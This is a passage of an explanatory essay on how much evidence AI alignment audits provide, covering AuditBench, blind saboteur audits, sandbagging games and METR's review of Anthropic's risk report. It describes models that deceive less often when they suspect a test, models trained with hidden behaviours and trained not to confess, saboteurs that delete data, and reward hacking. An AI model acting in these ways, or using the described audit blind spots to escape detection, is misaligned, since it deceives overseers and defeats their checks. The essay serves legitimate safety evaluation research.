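Suppose a model deceives in 1% of transcripts in deployment but in only 0.1% when it suspects a test. The strict threshold then flags 0.15% of the test transcripts, which is much closer to the 0.10% expected from a clean model than to the 0.60% expected from one that deceives in 1%. Here, too, more testing makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. After 3,000 test transcripts, she would have about 10 bits of evidence for the clean model, which multiplies its odds against the alternative by about 1,000.

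One way to look for this problem is to make tests more realistic and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic describes an experiment that gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The audits' "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tasks didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring for that behaviour. But with a win rate of only a third, models could still recognise many of the tests, and a model that hides serious misconduct might not hide small cheats.

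The detection rate can also vary between models. At the strict threshold, a model that deceives in 2% of transcripts and is caught a quarter of the time has the same 0.60% flag rate as one that deceives in 1% and is caught half the time. So GPT-6 Astra's lower flag count doesn't show that it misbehaves less than its predecessor.

### How much a result informs different people

Mutual information about a transcript depends on the base rate. For a question about one model there is no base rate, so a person's own prior probability takes its place. Consider an audit that detects 90% of misaligned models and wrongly accuses 5% of ordinary ones. The error rates are those of the loose threshold, but each case is now a whole model:

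| Probability of misalignment before the audit | Expected information | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.033 bits | 15.4% |
| 50% | 0.62 bits | 94.7% |
| 99% | 0.028 bits | 99.9% |

A positive result provides the same 4.2 bits of evidence to all three people. But the person who starts at 50% can expect to learn roughly twenty times as much from the audit as either of the others, who are already nearly sure. Calling an audit informative is therefore incomplete without stating the person's starting probability.

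Priors matter even more when people use today's models to predict later ones. Suppose a legislator gives a 50% probability to the view that AI systems never secretly work against their developers, and a safety researcher gives it 2%. Both think that, if this view is wrong, today's model does so with a probability of 30% and a much later model with a probability of 60%, independently. Catching today's model would raise the legislator's probability for the later model from 30% to 60%, but the researcher's only from 59% to 60%. The researcher might call the experiment uninformative and the legislator might call it decisive, and both would be right. (An experiment with little expected information can still be worth running if an unlikely result would stop a dangerous release.)

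### AuditBench

An audit of a whole model is itself a classifier, and measuring its error rates takes many models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) faced this problem in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, where they trained programs to carry out audits. One program estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. Each classifier has only one gap, so they trained 1,650 small classifiers to get enough examples. Four language models were enough for detecting lies, because every reply is an example.

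Nobody can train 1,650 large language models for this purpose. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third writes programs that pass only the visible tests. The team trained each behaviour into the model with either example conversations or fictional documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

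The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. In most configurations, it also has one extra tool. The audit succeeds if a language-model judge marks any of the guesses as correct. The benchmark covers more than 11,000 audits, with 13 configurations and 16 runs for each model.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The method of training mattered as much as the tool. Across tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage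 points. An earlier project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reported that its agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but success rates are hard to compare because they depend so heavily on how researchers trained the models.

These success rates resemble a true positive rate. They don't account for false positives, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses carry no penalty. An agent that ends each run with ten guesses would also make ten accusations against a model with no planted behaviour. The default agent recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs on the models that had it, but this is impressive only if it rarely makes the same guess about the other 52 models.

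A person who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random, without questioning the model, and include the right one 71% of the time. That is more often than the agent managed with any tool. The comparison is unfair because the agent doesn't have the list, but it shows why the score needs a baseline. One option is to count how often each run's guesses match the behaviours planted in the other models.

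False accusations do occur. Sheshadri and colleagues report that one tool, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, often made models admit to misalignment they didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. They also acknowledge that an agent may find a real problem and get no credit for it, because the original model had quirks of its own.

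The models may also not reliably show the behaviours planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with an ordinary one, Qwen3-14B, using criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over Qwen3-14B had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had required only that each model show its behaviour more than the untrained model does. Some failed audits may therefore involve models that rarely show their labelled behaviour, in which case the success rate would understate the agent's ability.

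### Blind audits with ordinary models

An audit can reveal false accusations only if its targets include ordinary models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They also trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. A human auditor, who didn't know which models were which, had two hours to examine the results of an automated audit. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both ordinary models.

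The automated audit alone identified only one saboteur. It produced about 2,100 test conversations from 700 sets of instructions, and its scores for individual conversations nearly always reflected the sabotage correctly. But two saboteurs had average scores no worse than those of the ordinary models, which also misbehaved erratically. The auditor caught these two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. As with the loose threshold, averaging obscured the informative flags by mixing them with many others.

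The choice of clean model also mattered. Both ordinary models in the audit had significantly higher misalignment scores than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues note that comparing average scores against that version would have exposed all three saboteurs. The same comparison would also have cast suspicion on the two ordinary models.

Five correct answers out of five is a good result, but it leaves the error rates almost unknown. The exact 95% interval is 29% to 100% for the share of such saboteurs that the audit detects, and 0 to 84% for the share of ordinary models it wrongly accuses. By contrast, in the first phase of a blind audit reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors wrongly accused all three benign models. Taylor, Black and colleagues caution that their ten models are too few to estimate error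 rates.

Developers mostly use audits for reassurance, so the strength of the evidence from a clean result matters most. If an audit detects 58% of misaligned models and never flags an ordinary one, a clean result multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.42, which is 1.3 bits of evidence that the model is not misaligned. At a detection rate of 22%, a clean result provides less than 0.4 bits, even though a flag from the same audit would still prove that the model is misaligned.

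### The dispute over alignment assessments

Developers express considerable confidence in their assessments. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage the company. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report finds "significant reassurance" about most of the routes it considers, though not enough to rely on without analyzing each more closely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no sabotage of research in tests of three Anthropic models. It adds that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

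The most detailed criticism comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity (TPR) of the alignment assessment. METR thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and suspected there were others. It said that several of the report's supporting claims would remain weak without more analysis and experiments.

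The dispute is about how much evidence the tests provide. Two people can disagree about that and still agree on the final probability, because someone who already considered catastrophe very unlikely can accept an estimate of "very low" after a weak test. The agreement between METR and Anthropic is therefore not evidence that the assessment would have caught a misaligned model.

Other critics in 2026 object to how developers produce the evidence. Some point out that the models grading an assessment often come from the same family as the model under test. If they share its blind spots, agreement among them is like repeated flags from one classifier. Others worry that developers test many versions during training and release one that passes. Suppose an audit detects 80% of misaligned models and clears 95% of ordinary ones. A clean result then provides 2.2 bits of reassurance. But if a developer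 audits ten misaligned versions and the misses are independent, at least one will pass 89% of the time. Knowing only that some version passed then provides less than 0.2 bits. How much this applies to a company depends on how it chooses versions, which outsiders can rarely check.

Weak evidence is also a problem for claims of misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of what they call anthropomorphic misalignment need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. An evaluator who requires a known false positive rate before accepting a finding that a model is safe should also require one before accepting a finding that it is misaligned.

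METR also says it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record avoids some weaknesses of artificial tests, because the work is real and the volume is far larger. However, it is evidence only against misbehaviour that would have become visible within those weeks, and a developer doesn't yet have it when deciding whether to release a model.
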